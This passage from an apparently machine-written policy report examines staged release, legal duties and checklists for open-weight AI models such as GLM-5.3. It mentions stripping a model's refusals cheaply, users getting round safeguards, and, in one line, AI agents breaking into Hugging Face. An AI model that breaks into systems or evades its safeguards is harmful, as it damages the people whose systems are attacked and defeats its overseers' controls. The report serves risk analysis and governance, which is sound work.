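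The full model's licence unusually requires any company with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement could improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, but it exempts smaller hosts and private copies, which attackers are more likely to use.

### What staging can reveal and what it can't undo

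A stage is worth the delay if it could change the decision. In an invented example, publishing a model's weights would bring $10 million of benefits a year, but would have an 80% chance of causing $4 million of harm a year and a 20% chance of causing $60 million. The expected harm is $15.2 million a year, so publishing at once would lose $5.2 million on average in the first year.

Suppose the developer first hosts the model for three months and publishes only if the evidence looks good. Leaving aside what happens during those months, the average result for the first year is:

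*Stage that always reveals the truth: 0.75 × 0.8 × $6 million = $3.6 million gained*

*Stage that misses half the bad cases: 0.75 × (0.8 × $6 million − 0.1 × $50 million) = $0.15 million lost*

The value of a release stage depends almost entirely on whether it can detect the harm that public weights would cause. A stage that misses half the bad cases is slightly worse than never publishing the weights.

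Hosted access can show how people get round refusals, what misuse they attempt and which software flaws the model finds, but not what they would do with an altered copy that nobody monitors. An attacker who knows that the weights will be released in two weeks can also wait. Little misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the release decision also has to rely on tampering tests.

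Staging also gives defenders a head start. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. But two weeks is often too short to fix such flaws and get users to install the fixes. After publication, attackers can use the same model to look for flaws that remain unfixed.

A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, even if it released the model in stages. Thinking Machines therefore insists that its stages don't automatically end with public weights. Announcing a publication date in advance weakens that safeguard, because the developer then has to justify stopping.

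### The law in late 2026

The EU AI Act exempts developers from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model if they publish its weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly, so the security-review clause might disqualify GLM-5.3 from this exemption. Flash has a standard open-source licence without that clause.

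The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Toh and Jain note that the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, however they release them. These duties come from the Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, to which Tse and colleagues attribute them, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code accounts for developers' very limited ability to monitor public weights by putting more emphasis on safeguards before release and warnings to users.

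People who modify a model can become legally responsible as its provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold for this, which is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. That threshold would cover a company that retrains a model heavily, but not cheap but dangerous changes such as removing GLM-5.3's refusals, which cost about $4,400. Other laws may still apply to anyone who causes harm with the altered copy.

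California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, and it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. Developers don't need permission under the law to release a model. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, so the reporting duty will reveal less about downloaded models than about hosted ones. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

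The federal government relies on voluntary review. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access 30 days before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for publishing models. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that, as of August, open-weight models were exempt even from the voluntary review, though officials were considering including them. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because early warning is most valuable for a release that nobody can reverse. Thirty days would also have been long enough for CAISI's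 work on GLM-5.2.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues describe these as recommendations.

### Demonstrated harm or demonstrated safety

Much of the policy dispute is about who has to prove what. The July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, warns against "premature restrictions" and wants protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and adapt. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in after the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests, which supports this argument.

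The letter's other main argument is that if a few companies control the best models, their customers depend on those companies' prices, rules and judgement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in August. Meta and the other signatories have money at stake, but a hospital or a small country could make the same argument without a commercial interest.

Özcan and colleagues want companies to publish weights only if they can show credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't reassure them, because the first clear evidence of danger could come after people had copied the model worldwide. They also point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

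Toh and Jain go further and would never make the most capable models downloadable. They sort models into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose, and the strictest result on any of these four decides a model's tier. An independent body would assign the tiers, and only vetted organisations would get hosted access to models in the top tier.

Taken literally, both standards of proof fail for public weights, because proof of harm comes too late to prevent the release and nobody can prove that every future copy will be safe. A more practical rule would require a developer to test altered copies, show that the added risk falls below a limit set in advance, and let an outsider check the work. Toh and Jain's ban would protect few people if an equally capable model were already public, and it would give whoever runs the tiers the kind of power the letter's signatories fear. The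 letter's argument is weakest for a model that would be the most capable one available to the public, because hosted access can help many defenders first, though not those who must keep their data on their own machines.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open models with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. DeepLearning.AI responded that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to gain full control in the browser tests described earlier. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same benchmark than the older Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's failure is little evidence about what GLM-5.3 can do.

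### When to reassess, and what hosts can still do

Earlier sections gave several reasons to retest a model, including a more open form of release, better agent software and derivatives with new abilities. The developer should also reopen the assessment if:

- the model is involved in a serious incident, or somebody finds a new way past its safeguards;
- a derivative becomes very popular;
- an independent study contradicts an assumption behind the decision.

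A developer should also schedule regular reviews, because small increases across many releases can add up without any single event triggering a review. The release decision can change in either direction. Thinking Machines expects some models it holds back to become safe enough to publish as defences improve.

Tse and colleagues accept that if a public model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. The developer can warn defenders, publish a corrected version and keep its next model private, but hosting platforms can do more.

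Download sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope can remove or restrict dangerous copies and require uploaders to name the original model and keep its warnings. Hugging Face lists three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, but it may not recognise a copy whose uploader hides its origin. Researchers are developing ways to infer which model a copy came from and to mark weights so that copies remain recognisable. A determined person can defeat both methods with some effort.

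Companies that run models for customers have more control. They can apply most of a closed developer's controls and stop serving an altered model within hours, though neither step affects private copies. A developer should agree on contacts and procedures with the main hosts before publishing, since it will have no authority over them afterwards.

### A checklist for each release type

For every release, the developer should record the attackers, paths to harm, baselines and acceptable level of added risk before seeing the test results. The developer should also name the person who will decide and an outsider who will check the evidence, then follow the column for the planned release.

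| Step | Closed | Gated download | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record what people get | Model version, tools, filters and any fine-tuning service | Weights, terms and who may apply | Weights, licence and any published filters | Also the data, code and description of any data filtering |
| Assume these attackers | Customers who evade safeguards, and thieves | Approved holders, and anyone if a copy leaks | Everyone, with an expert-modified copy | Also experts who can retrain a small model |
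| Test these versions | The product, the model without safeguards, and any version customers can tune | As released, without refusals, trained in the harmful field, and compressed | Same as gated | Also a retrained version, if the model is small and specialised |
| Count these safeguards | Those that held up in tests of the whole system | Applicant checks, and data filtering that survived tampering | Only data filtering that survived tampering | Same, allowing for a published account of the filter |
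| Check the law | EU duties, SB 53 | Same; gating probably rules out the EU exemption | Whether the licence qualifies for the EU exemption and the model has systemic risk | Same as open-weight |
| Stage the release | A few users, then more | Hosted access, then downloads | Vetted testers, then monitored hosting, then weights | Same, with data and code last |
| Release if | Safeguards keep the risk acceptable and repairs are fast | The risk would stay acceptable after a leak | The risk is acceptable for altered copies, permanently | Same, with the data and code public |
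| Prepare for trouble | Rehearse repairs, bans and withdrawal | Keep a list of holders and a way to stop new downloads | Agree on procedures with download sites and hosts | Same as open-weight |
| Watch for | New bypasses, stolen weights, bulk copying of answers | Leaks and copies posted publicly | Dangerous derivatives and better agent software | Also cheaper retraining |
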